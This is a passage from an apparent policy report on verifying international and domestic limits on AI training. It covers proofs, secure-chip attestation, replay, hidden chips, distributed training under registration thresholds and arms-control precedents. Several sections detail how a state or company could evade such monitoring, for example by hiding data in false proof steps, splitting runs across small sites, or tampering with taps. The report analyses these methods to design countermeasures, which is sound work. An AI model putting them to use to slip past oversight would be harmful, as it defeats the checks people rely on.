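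Long contexts weaken this argument. A model computes each token from all the text before it, so a proof that starts from the text also has to cover the processing of every earlier token. With 10,000 tokens of context, proving one token could take 10,000 times as much computation. The same amount of computation would then cover only one token in ten trillion, and the Prover could hide 60 terabytes before it faced the same risk.

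Models normally store their intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the Prover could commit to these results and prove only the newest step. But the Prover could then use each false step to hide data in the stored results as well as in the token. If those results took up 30 kilobytes per token, three billion false steps would be enough to hide 90 terabytes.

Newer systems avoid most of this problem by proving all the tokens of a text together. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a text of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for one of 16,384, so a text four times as long took only 4.3 times as long. At FlashProve's highest overhead, the Prover could prove about one reply in 94,000 with 0.1 percent of its computing.

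*FlashProve-Next* (2026) already relies on sampling, because proving a reply from a small model with 0.6 billion weights took about 103 times as long as producing it. The provider would commit to every response but prove at most 1 percent of them, to keep the total time spent on proving at or below the time spent serving the model.

The argument doesn't apply to whole training steps, because a run has relatively few steps, each very large. If a proof took 5 × 10⁵ times as much computing as the step it covered, proving one step out of 100,000 would take five times as much computing as the entire run. The Verifier has to sample much smaller pieces, which is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check individual numbers within a step.

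### What a secure chip can sign for

A trusted execution environment (TEE) needs much less computation than a proof because the chip does the work only once. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. When a protected program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash together with a random number from the Verifier. The random number prevents the Prover from reusing an old statement. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against a list of approved programs. This procedure is called attestation.

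The chip can use its normal arithmetic, and the only extra work is some encryption and the signature. Training wouldn't have to be exactly repeatable either. Baker and colleagues note that some on-chip security features are already common, because companies want them for their own cybersecurity.

Attestation shows which program ran, but an approved training program could run on forbidden data. The signed statement would therefore also have to cover the program's inputs and results, as in the workload certificates that Baker and colleagues describe. Disguised code, weights and data would still be hard to recognize.

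A rival state also has reason to doubt the signature. If the United States and China both used Nvidia chips, China would have to trust that Nvidia had not given American data centers the keys needed to sign false statements. The United States would have the same worry about chips made in China. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies own the designs of such hardware, and that an international agreement can't depend on one company's supply chain.

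A Prover with unlimited physical access to the chip could also extract its key and forge signatures, as with the signed logs that Shavit considered. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a note from the consultancy noze, Nvidia's declared security for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. The Verifier could not tell a forged signature from a real one and would have no second calculation to compare it with, so attestation between states would still depend on inspections.

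These objections are weaker when the Prover is a company and the regulator trusts the manufacturer. Ansari likewise distinguishes commercial actors from states when assessing how secure such hardware must be.

New chips designed for verification might earn more trust, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect them to take six to ten years. In the meantime, an early version of their own design could use attestation, with a network card running signed software to hash the traffic instead of a separate tap. Operators could install the card in existing clusters, but the team considers it more vulnerable to anyone who can tamper with its software or supply chain, and wants the Verifier's own taps to replace it.

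## How might a state cheat, and what would catch it?

Replay, cryptographic proofs and secure chips all check work that the Prover has declared. A state could try to cheat by deceiving whoever runs these checks or by avoiding the checks.

| Way of cheating | What it defeats | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips or sites | Every check that starts from a declaration, including replay | Chip tracking, satellites, energy data, intelligence, whistleblowers |
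| Work spread over small sites or several parties | Size limits that determine which sites inspectors monitor | A shared chip registry, lower registration limits, challenge inspections |
| Misdescribed work on known chips | The declaration | Replay, compute accounting, bandwidth limits, memory wipes |
| False evidence from tampered equipment | Taps, sensors and replay clusters | Random inspections, physical security, interviews |
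| Open withdrawal | The agreement as a whole | Plans made in advance for the chips |

### Hidden chips

The team behind Plan A estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate appears in a passage quoted in the comments on *additional research for plan a*, a post by a team member. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by another team member, gives a median of roughly 0.5 percent. The comments also give a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. The team says its members had different intuitions about these numbers and remain very uncertain.

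Even half a percent would allow a lot of training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second each, 1.5 million H100s could match Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would therefore fail against a hidden project this large. Plan A accepts the risk because the monitored projects would have far more computing power, which should keep a secret project behind.

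How far a covert project falls behind depends partly on how much research leaks. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* estimates that a covert project could use 38 percent of the progress made elsewhere if all training methods were public, compared with 7 percent under strict secrecy. Publishing research makes replay easier to accept, but it also helps anyone with hidden chips. The post estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a covert project overtakes AI development under the deal, or is on course to.

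Export controls offer some evidence of how well governments can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Inspectors under a treaty would have access that export controls don't provide, but they would also face a government trying to hide chips. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) reports that China's spy agency is already running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips.

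Satellites and energy data are most useful for detecting large sites, which use as much power as a city and give off heat that is hard to hide. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems compiled from public sources, but it covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of existing AI supercomputer capacity. The think tank IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing that don't need another state's permission.

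*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on inference verification, reports that intelligence agencies' past counts of covert assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15 percent. According to the post, chips should be easier to count than missiles, but it would probably still be hard to tell whether China had diverted 5 percent of its computing. If China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing, that 5 percent equals Plan A's half a percent of the world total. A 15 percent error in estimating China's computing would therefore be three times the amount the Verifier is looking for. Shavit's plan to count chips at the factory should be more accurate, but it would cover only new chips.

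### Whistleblowers and interviews

A hidden site needs people to buy the chips, install them and keep them running. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one report is about 10 percent a year, and with 1,000 it is 63 percent.

Rewards might raise the chances that a whistleblower exposes cheating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money and received $83 million out of a $415 million settlement.

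A state can stop its staff from contacting a foreign Verifier, and it can threaten their families. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees can talk without seeking out an inspector. Baker and colleagues think better lie detection might eventually make interviews more useful, but warn that governments could abuse it. The state can also choose loyal people for a hidden project, and they may believe in it.

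### Many small sites

Large training runs usually take place in one data center because the chips exchange gradients after every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes. If the sites do this every 20 steps and compress the changes 150-fold, they send about a three-thousandth as much data. An ordinary internet connection may then be enough, and no single site has to be large enough to attract attention.

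In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), a researcher at MIRI, examines what distributed training means for MIRI's draft agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft requires owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a developer could train in about two years using only sites below the registration threshold.

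| Size of run | Where this threshold appears | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Computing used, relative to an ordinary run that gives an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 times |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 4.3 times |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 12 times |

The last column follows from two losses in Rahman's model. Some computing is wasted because the copies drift apart between exchanges and the sites have to compress what they send. Each site's limited memory also forces the developer to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

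The estimates are much better supported for small runs than for large ones. The largest published run using this family of methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about half of MIRI's limit but about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP. The simulator's main efficiency figures are based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good data and that the sites finish each round together. Still, a treaty that banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP could not rely on a rule that leaves groups of 16 H100s unmonitored.

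Rahman proposes that owners also register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would prevent a cheater from choosing chips with unusually large memories. The cheater would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more.

The paper also rates other countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states |
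|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Location checks would measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. If many chips stopped replying, inspectors would know something was wrong. But many chips already in use lack the necessary firmware, and a cheater could combine them with newer ones.

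Bandwidth limits are more useful in a known data center, where inspectors can control every cable, than on the public internet. A small site could use an ordinary household connection, and slowing everyone's internet enough to stop such a site would be politically unacceptable. Traffic monitoring fails because most traffic is encrypted and the site's traffic volume need not look unusual.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of this research, concludes that a combination of measures would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. Its argument assumes tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, so it is weaker for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, which would need 34 sites, or perhaps 170 with the memory limit. Rahman also rates no countermeasure above "medium" against a state. However, inspectors who found one site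 might find evidence there leading to the others. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since some training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

### Several parties acting together

A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a job below the limit. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this compute structuring and warns that it would be hard to detect unless the companies share information. In one training run over the internet, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, so there was little regular traffic to notice.

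A state might cheat on a treaty by colluding with its cloud companies or by pooling chips with allied states. Shavit's proposal would require inspectors to treat all these chips as one stock, but this helps only if every state with many chips takes part.

Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means within a decade. Ansari also cites the more sceptical argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling computer networks in general. Rahman's results don't support conclusions that strong. The largest runs would still need thousands of sites and billions of dollars' worth of chips, so financial investigations and chip registries would have some chance of exposing them.

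### Reinforcement learning on declared chips

At a known site, a state might submit a false transcript or do extra work that compute accounting misses. Reinforcement learning makes both kinds of cheating harder to recognize. Most of its computing goes into the model's attempts at a task. These attempts are ordinary inference, so they need little bandwidth and don't produce the power patterns that classifiers use to detect training.

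A state could therefore get more out of its declared and hidden chips by using them together. In principle, it could generate the attempts at a declared site and would then need only a small hidden site to update the weights. So the Verifier can't assume that a hidden site too small for a whole training run is harmless.

Replay gives some protection, because attempts by a secret model would not match the output of the approved one. But the match has to be close. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the share of output that existing prototypes can't verify at about 1 percent, and argues that at least one of the following is necessary:

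- Compute or memory accounting covers more than 95 percent of what the declared servers do.
- Operators wipe the servers' memory every few minutes.
- Replay leaves less than 0.01 percent of the output open to hidden messages.

The post estimates that any one of these would probably delay training by at least a year with current algorithms. Its author at first doubted that anyone could build them quickly, but later added that replay and memory checks are probably workable. Exact replay of inference, as Cankaya proposes, would help close the gap. All these measures work by restricting communication, so a new algorithm that needed less communication would weaken them.

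### Tampered equipment

A state could also interfere with the devices that check its declaration, or send data out of the building by routes that bypass the network taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* surveys these routes and the defenses against them. It assesses whether inspectors can have a high enough chance of catching cheating, a lower standard than blocking every leak.

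Whistleblowers and interviews are valuable here because they don't depend on the equipment. Someone has to design and install the tampering, and inspectors can question the staff of a declared site, whereas they may not know who works at a hidden one.

### When would the risk of detection deter a state?

By Cankaya's rule for covert adversaries, a state will comply if:

p × L > G

Here p is the chance of detection, L is what the state would lose if caught, and G is what it would gain by cheating.

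If a model gave a state a decisive military advantage, the gain from cheating (G) could exceed the loss from being caught (L). Even certain detection (p = 1) would then not deter the state, which might accept being caught once it had the model.

That calculation assumes that a state caught cheating keeps what it gained. If the Verifier detects the project early and the other side can stop it, the state gains only when it escapes detection. The condition then becomes:

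p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G / (G + L)

If the gain is ten times the loss, the Verifier now needs a 91 percent chance of timely detection. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of the segments were false, the Verifier could reach that by replaying 47 segments instead of 20. But a state with so much to gain would be more likely to use hidden chips, and the Verifier can't raise the odds of detecting those just by drawing more samples.

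The longer a hidden project runs, the more likely the Verifier is to find it. If the project had a 5 percent chance of being found each month, the chance would be 26 percent over six months and 71 percent over two years. A state could finish sooner by using more chips, but it would then have more purchases, buildings and staff to conceal. Neither figure reaches 91 percent, so deterrence would also require a heavier penalty or a smaller gain. The gain might be smaller if the government feared losing control of a powerful model.

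### Open withdrawal

A state could also comply for years, benefit from the agreement and then leave. Replay can't prevent this, but it can give the other side some confidence that the departing state has not already trained a forbidden model at its declared sites.

*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* treats the breakdown of an agreement as a bigger risk than secret cheating. It cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. By then the world would have many more chips, and a renewed race could move faster than the one the agreement interrupted.

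Plan A proposes putting new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would be near its rival, so they would be hard to defend if the deal collapsed. Each country would be expected to destroy its chips as it left, and both would fall back on smaller stocks agreed in advance. This depends on each side believing that the destruction would work, and on neither seizing the other's site first. A state could also still keep copies of models it had already trained.

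## What do arms-control inspections show about declarations and spot checks?

For more than fifty years, states have checked declarations about weapons and dangerous materials by inspecting a sample of what the declarations cover. Replay would check declared training runs in the same way, so the record of these inspections gives some idea of how well replay might work under a treaty.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, written with James McKeon) separates two verification traditions that people who write about AI tend to mix. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a state's civilian nuclear program stays civilian, while arms-control treaties let rival states check each other's compliance with agreed weapons limits.

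### Nuclear material

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for agreements with states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Each state declares its nuclear material and records what enters, leaves and remains in each part of its plants. Inspectors take their own measurements, partly by random sampling, and calculate how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits.

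IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, soon enough to respond. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error, ten times the amount they are looking for. Compute accounting has the same difficulty, since the same percentage error lets more compute go unnoticed at a larger site.

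In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 field checks in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Iraq exposed the main gap in this system. Inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site they had already been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

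The protocol greatly affects what inspectors can conclude. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it was still looking into possible undeclared activities. It could also vouch only for declared material in 31 states without the protocol. A Verifier that relied on replay alone could similarly vouch for declared runs but not rule out undeclared ones.

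Inspectors have also caught a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the IAEA's samples indicated several operations. The IAEA demanded access to two sites that might hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The international response did not stop it from testing a bomb in 2006.

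Under the model agreement, the IAEA's board can report a state to the United Nations Security Council if inspectors can't verify that the state diverted no material. The board doesn't have to prove diversion. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule for a Prover that fails to produce a checkpoint.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. By 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared.

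Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. Before the pandemic they made about 241 of these visits a year, with roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection. They choose many of the plants by a weighted random draw and give up to five days' notice. Plant operators would struggle to remove incriminating equipment and residues in that time, but data center operators could erase their records in minutes. An AI inspector could safely give five days' notice only if the Prover had already handed over hash commitments.

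The challenge inspection is a stronger procedure for suspected cheating. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The organization's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

No member has ever used this procedure, even against Syria, which joined in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and kept using chemical weapons. International investigators blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017. Governments may hesitate because a challenge that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, may reveal its intelligence sources, and invites a challenge in return. The United States has also weakened the rule with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An AI treaty that relied on challenge inspections to find hidden data centers could have the same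 problem.

The convention lets the host protect unrelated secrets during a challenge inspection, an arrangement called managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, or ask inspectors to pick a limited number of rooms at random to inspect. It may also log off its computers, which would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection.

### Missiles and warheads

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, came into force in 2011. It allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The procedure resembled replay:

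1. The inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice of their arrival in the country, and named the base only once they were there.
2. The base stopped moving its missiles.
3. The hosts declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried.
4. The inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design.

As in replay, the hosts had to commit to the whole declaration before they knew which part the inspectors would check. The chance of catching a violation is also calculated the same way. If 5 percent of a country's missiles carried extra warheads and inspectors picked ten missiles a year at random, they would have a 40 percent chance of finding a violation in one year and a 92 percent chance over five years.

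The treaty could rely on such a small sample because extra warheads would be useful only while they stayed on the missiles, where later inspections might find them. A forbidden training run may be over in a month or two, and the Prover keeps the trained model. An AI Verifier would therefore need a high chance of detecting one within weeks.

In 2005, under the earlier START treaty (in force from 1994 to 2009), the US government complained that the covers on some Russian missiles prevented its inspectors from confirming the number of warheads.

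The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START, almost all in the treaty's first nine years and at close to the full quota. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia blocked their return in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend it mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's growing arsenal. Better methods of counting warheads would not have kept the inspections going, because the obstacles were political.

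### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Members exchange some information each year but have no routine procedure for checking it. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other members had no right to inspect the site. Russia acknowledged the program only in 1992.

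Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. The technology also made agreement harder. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognize, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain valuable secrets unrelated to weapons.

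Daley places large AI clusters between silos and fermenters. They are big industrial sites that draw a lot of power, like silos, but they do many kinds of work, like fermenters. The same cluster may serve commercial products, lawful research, intelligence agencies and the military.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 a dispute over the number of inspections helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could detect most explosions in the air from a distance, but seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit the site to be sure, and Soviet leaders feared that they would spy.

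In December 1962, during talks on a nuclear test ban, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy two or three inspections a year, apparently believing that an American negotiator had said this would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven and Khrushchev was offering three. The two sides had also not agreed on how inspections would work. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors on the ground.

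Daley argues that both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, rather than a technical finding. A calculation with invented figures shows why experts couldn't have settled the matter. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year, and ten were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 37 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 68 percent chance. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would be 4 and 10 percent. Inspectors could improve these odds by visiting the most suspicious tremors first. But the calculation can't determine whether a 37 percent risk of exposure would deter a government, or whether four more visits would be worth the additional spying.

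The parties to an AI treaty would face the same kind of choice about how many segments to replay. They would also have to decide how seriously to take evasion methods that nobody has tried. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody was sure whether a state could dig such a cavity and hide the work. Opponents assumed it could, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Opponents of an AI treaty could make a similar argument about forged training transcripts, because nobody yet knows how hard they are to make.

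Better technology can still change what is politically possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. Under that treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

### What carries over to replay

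| Arms-control practice | Counterpart for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Compute accounting | Inspectors can weigh material again later, but chip time is gone once it has passed |
| Counting the warheads on one missile | Replaying one segment | Warheads can be counted from outside, while replay requires the data and the program |
| Freezing movements before the choice of missile | Hash commitments before the choice of segment | The hashes must come from the original run, or the Prover can commit to a forgery |
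| Managed access | Replay on an isolated cluster | A machine, not a person, sees the secrets, so both sides have to trust the machine |
| Visits under the Additional Protocol; challenge inspections | The search for hidden chips | Replay can't help until inspectors have found the chips |

The comparison between computing and nuclear material has spread beyond treaty specialists. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests tracking the computing each country uses for military AI in a similar way to nuclear material.

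Isolated replay could protect secrets better than managed access. An article in Lawfare argues that computing on private data and releasing only the result is much better than letting inspectors look at sensitive material. The nuclear model agreement has a simpler version of this idea: a state can insist that inspectors examine its most sensitive plant designs on its own premises, as long as the documents remain available for another look. Cankaya's sealed room would apply the same principle to weights and data.

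### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear work leaves physical traces. The IAEA (2025) reported to its board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. A chip retains no comparable trace of an old calculation once its owner has wiped the memory and deleted the logs. Inspectors who arrive late may find the chips but be unable to tell what ran on them. AI verification therefore depends on records secured during the run.

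Access can also end suddenly. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to inspect the Iranian nuclear sites affected by the war of June 2025. AI inspectors who lost access for a year could resume compute accounting only if trusted devices had kept recording in the meantime.

A forbidden model is also much harder to eliminate than a weapon, because a state that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have another copy. When inspectors watch workers cut up a missile or burn a tonne of nerve agent, they can be confident that it is gone.

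Chips have many more lawful uses than plutonium, so inspectors would see a great deal of commercial activity unrelated to the treaty. Much of that activity is secret, and so is the training run they came to check. A missile inspector can count warheads under a cover without learning how they work, but an AI inspector may need the data and code to decide whether a run was legal, and those are what the developer most wants to protect.

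A fixed limit on training FLOP also becomes weaker as algorithms improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as they are now. Daley adds that finished models can gain abilities by using more compute when they answer a question, without a new training run.

Some nuclear treaties rested on a rough balance in which neither side expected to win. Daley warns that this reason for restraint may be missing if one country expects to gain a lasting monopoly by developing advanced AI first.

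### Asking for adequate verification

Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for the United States, gave a well-known definition of effective verification in 1988. Under his definition, inspectors had to detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit, but they didn't have to catch every violation.

For AI, this standard could greatly reduce the number of inspections. Under Shavit's formula, a 99 percent chance of detection requires inspecting twice as many chips as a 90 percent chance, and a 99.9 percent chance requires three times as many. Random checks can't guarantee detection unless inspectors examine everything. If the parties decide that only runs at least twice the legal limit would be dangerous, they need about half as many inspections. To decide that, they must judge what a model from such a run could do,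 which is harder than judging what one extra missile could do.

Panda and McKeon advise against planning verification around worst cases. They think that governments can make costly responses out of fear of what a rival might be doing, and that domestic and international politics have been the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification. They still want technical work to start now, even though an agreement seems unlikely, and propose that experts from the two fields share what they know.

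Daley accepts that the aim should be adequate verification but expects a struggle over what counts as adequate. Better monitoring exposes more secrets, because an analyst can combine harmless-looking records to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The inspected state then restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets.

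To slow this cycle, Daley wants the inspected state to be able to see what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits it is still conjecture that this can be done against a determined state. The sealed replay room has the same purpose, but it limits only what the treaty's own equipment reveals. Intelligence agencies could still combine its results with satellite images and other sources.

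Shih and colleagues also present verification as a way to gain confidence, not certainty. They draw on past cooperation between the United States and China and emphasize research that both countries trust. There is a Cold War precedent in the work of American and Soviet scientists, who measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. Two years later, their countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests.

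Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements need not be harder than the problems nuclear arms control has already managed. That preparation would include developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and building an initial system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will.

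LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building an international framework, and should come first.

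## Could a national regulator use replay to check developers' claims?

Replay would be easier for a national regulator to use than for rival states, because a government can order a company to keep records, punish it for false statements and send inspectors into its offices. A company can't build its own secret chip supply or call on a spy agency. A domestic replay system therefore only needs to detect cheating by companies that fear penalties, so it can be less robust than one designed to withstand a hostile state.

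AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, takes a similar view of verification in general. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), it expects auditors embedded in AI companies to be sufficient for domestic rules. It thinks that with harsh enough penalties, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check how a company divides its computing. It wants hardware such as network taps mainly for agreements between states, and thinks companies are unlikely to physically tamper with their own data centers.

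A regulator could run the replay on ordinary rented chips, or load its own copy of the replay program onto the company's chips while its own staff watched, so it would have little use for Cankaya's sealed room with three rival clusters. It also knows which models are on sale, so it can demand a transcript that ends with the weights customers are using.

### Claims that replay could test

A company might claim, for example, that training its latest model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total. To check this, a regulator could ask for the transcript, replay some segments and count the operations.

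A company that had used more computing than it declared would have to shorten the transcript. If a run had 1,000 segments and the company declared 450, it could keep 449 real segments and replace the other 551 with one false segment that jumps across the gap. A regulator that replayed 20 segments chosen at random would have only about a 4 percent chance of picking the false one. But the weights would move unusually far in that segment, so the regulator could find it by comparing every pair of neighboring checkpoints, as Choi and colleagues do. If the company spread the jump over many segments, the random sample would probably include at least one of them.

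Claims about data are harder to test. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) notes that California requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation of their training data. Replay could support a company's claim that it trained a model mainly on licensed text, but not a claim that it left out one particular book.

Replay may be better suited to checking that a company did the safety training it describes. This stage is usually short, so the regulator might be able to repeat all of it instead of checking a sample that could miss a few false segments. If safety training took 1 percent of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, 1,000 H100s could repeat it in about three days. Reinforcement learning would make this harder, because the company would have to save the model's attempts and their scores. The transcript would also have to continue up to the released weights, since later training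 can undo earlier safety training. A match would show only that the training took place, and the regulator would need other tests of whether it made the model safer.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act already obliges developers to make claims about training compute. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025:

- Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose systemic risk. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.
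- Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model reaches the limit, or once the developer knows that it will. The developer must include evidence.
- Article 53 and Annex XI require developers of general-purpose models to document the training process, including the computing, time and energy used. They must give this information to the authorities on request.
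- Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from the developer.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to check what developers report. Outside experts wrote it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, so it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

The easiest check compares two estimates of the compute used in a run. One is calculated from the number of chips, their speed and the training time, and the other from the size of the model and the amount of data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer that used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could declare 9 × 10²⁴, just below the limit, without raising suspicion. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. They acknowledge that the method can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the figures. To verify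 the figures directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

Erben and colleagues also consider several other checks:

| Check | What the regulator could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Records from cloud companies | The most computing that a customer could have used for training | The developer may own the cloud company or divide its work among several; about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe |
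| Lists of large cloud customers and chip clusters | Which companies could carry out a large run | Most of the companies and clusters are outside the EU |
| Performance on tests | A rough estimate of the computing behind the model | Better algorithms can make a small run look like a large one |
| Whistleblowers | False reports and undeclared runs | Someone has to come forward |
| Shavit's 2023 system | Both false reports and undeclared runs | The technology is "not available yet" and would need worldwide cooperation |

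Some of these difficulties may be manageable. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect developers who split their work to avoid regulation, based on what cloud companies can realistically observe.

The judgment on Shavit's system still holds for the chips. Saleh K. pointed out in February 2026 that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log, and that whoever controls the machine can reset or forge its counters. But Erben and colleagues assess the whole system, and a regulator checking a declared model needs only part of it. To replay a declared run, the regulator needs the transcript, hash commitments and some chips. It doesn't need the weight snapshots, which are for finding undeclared runs.

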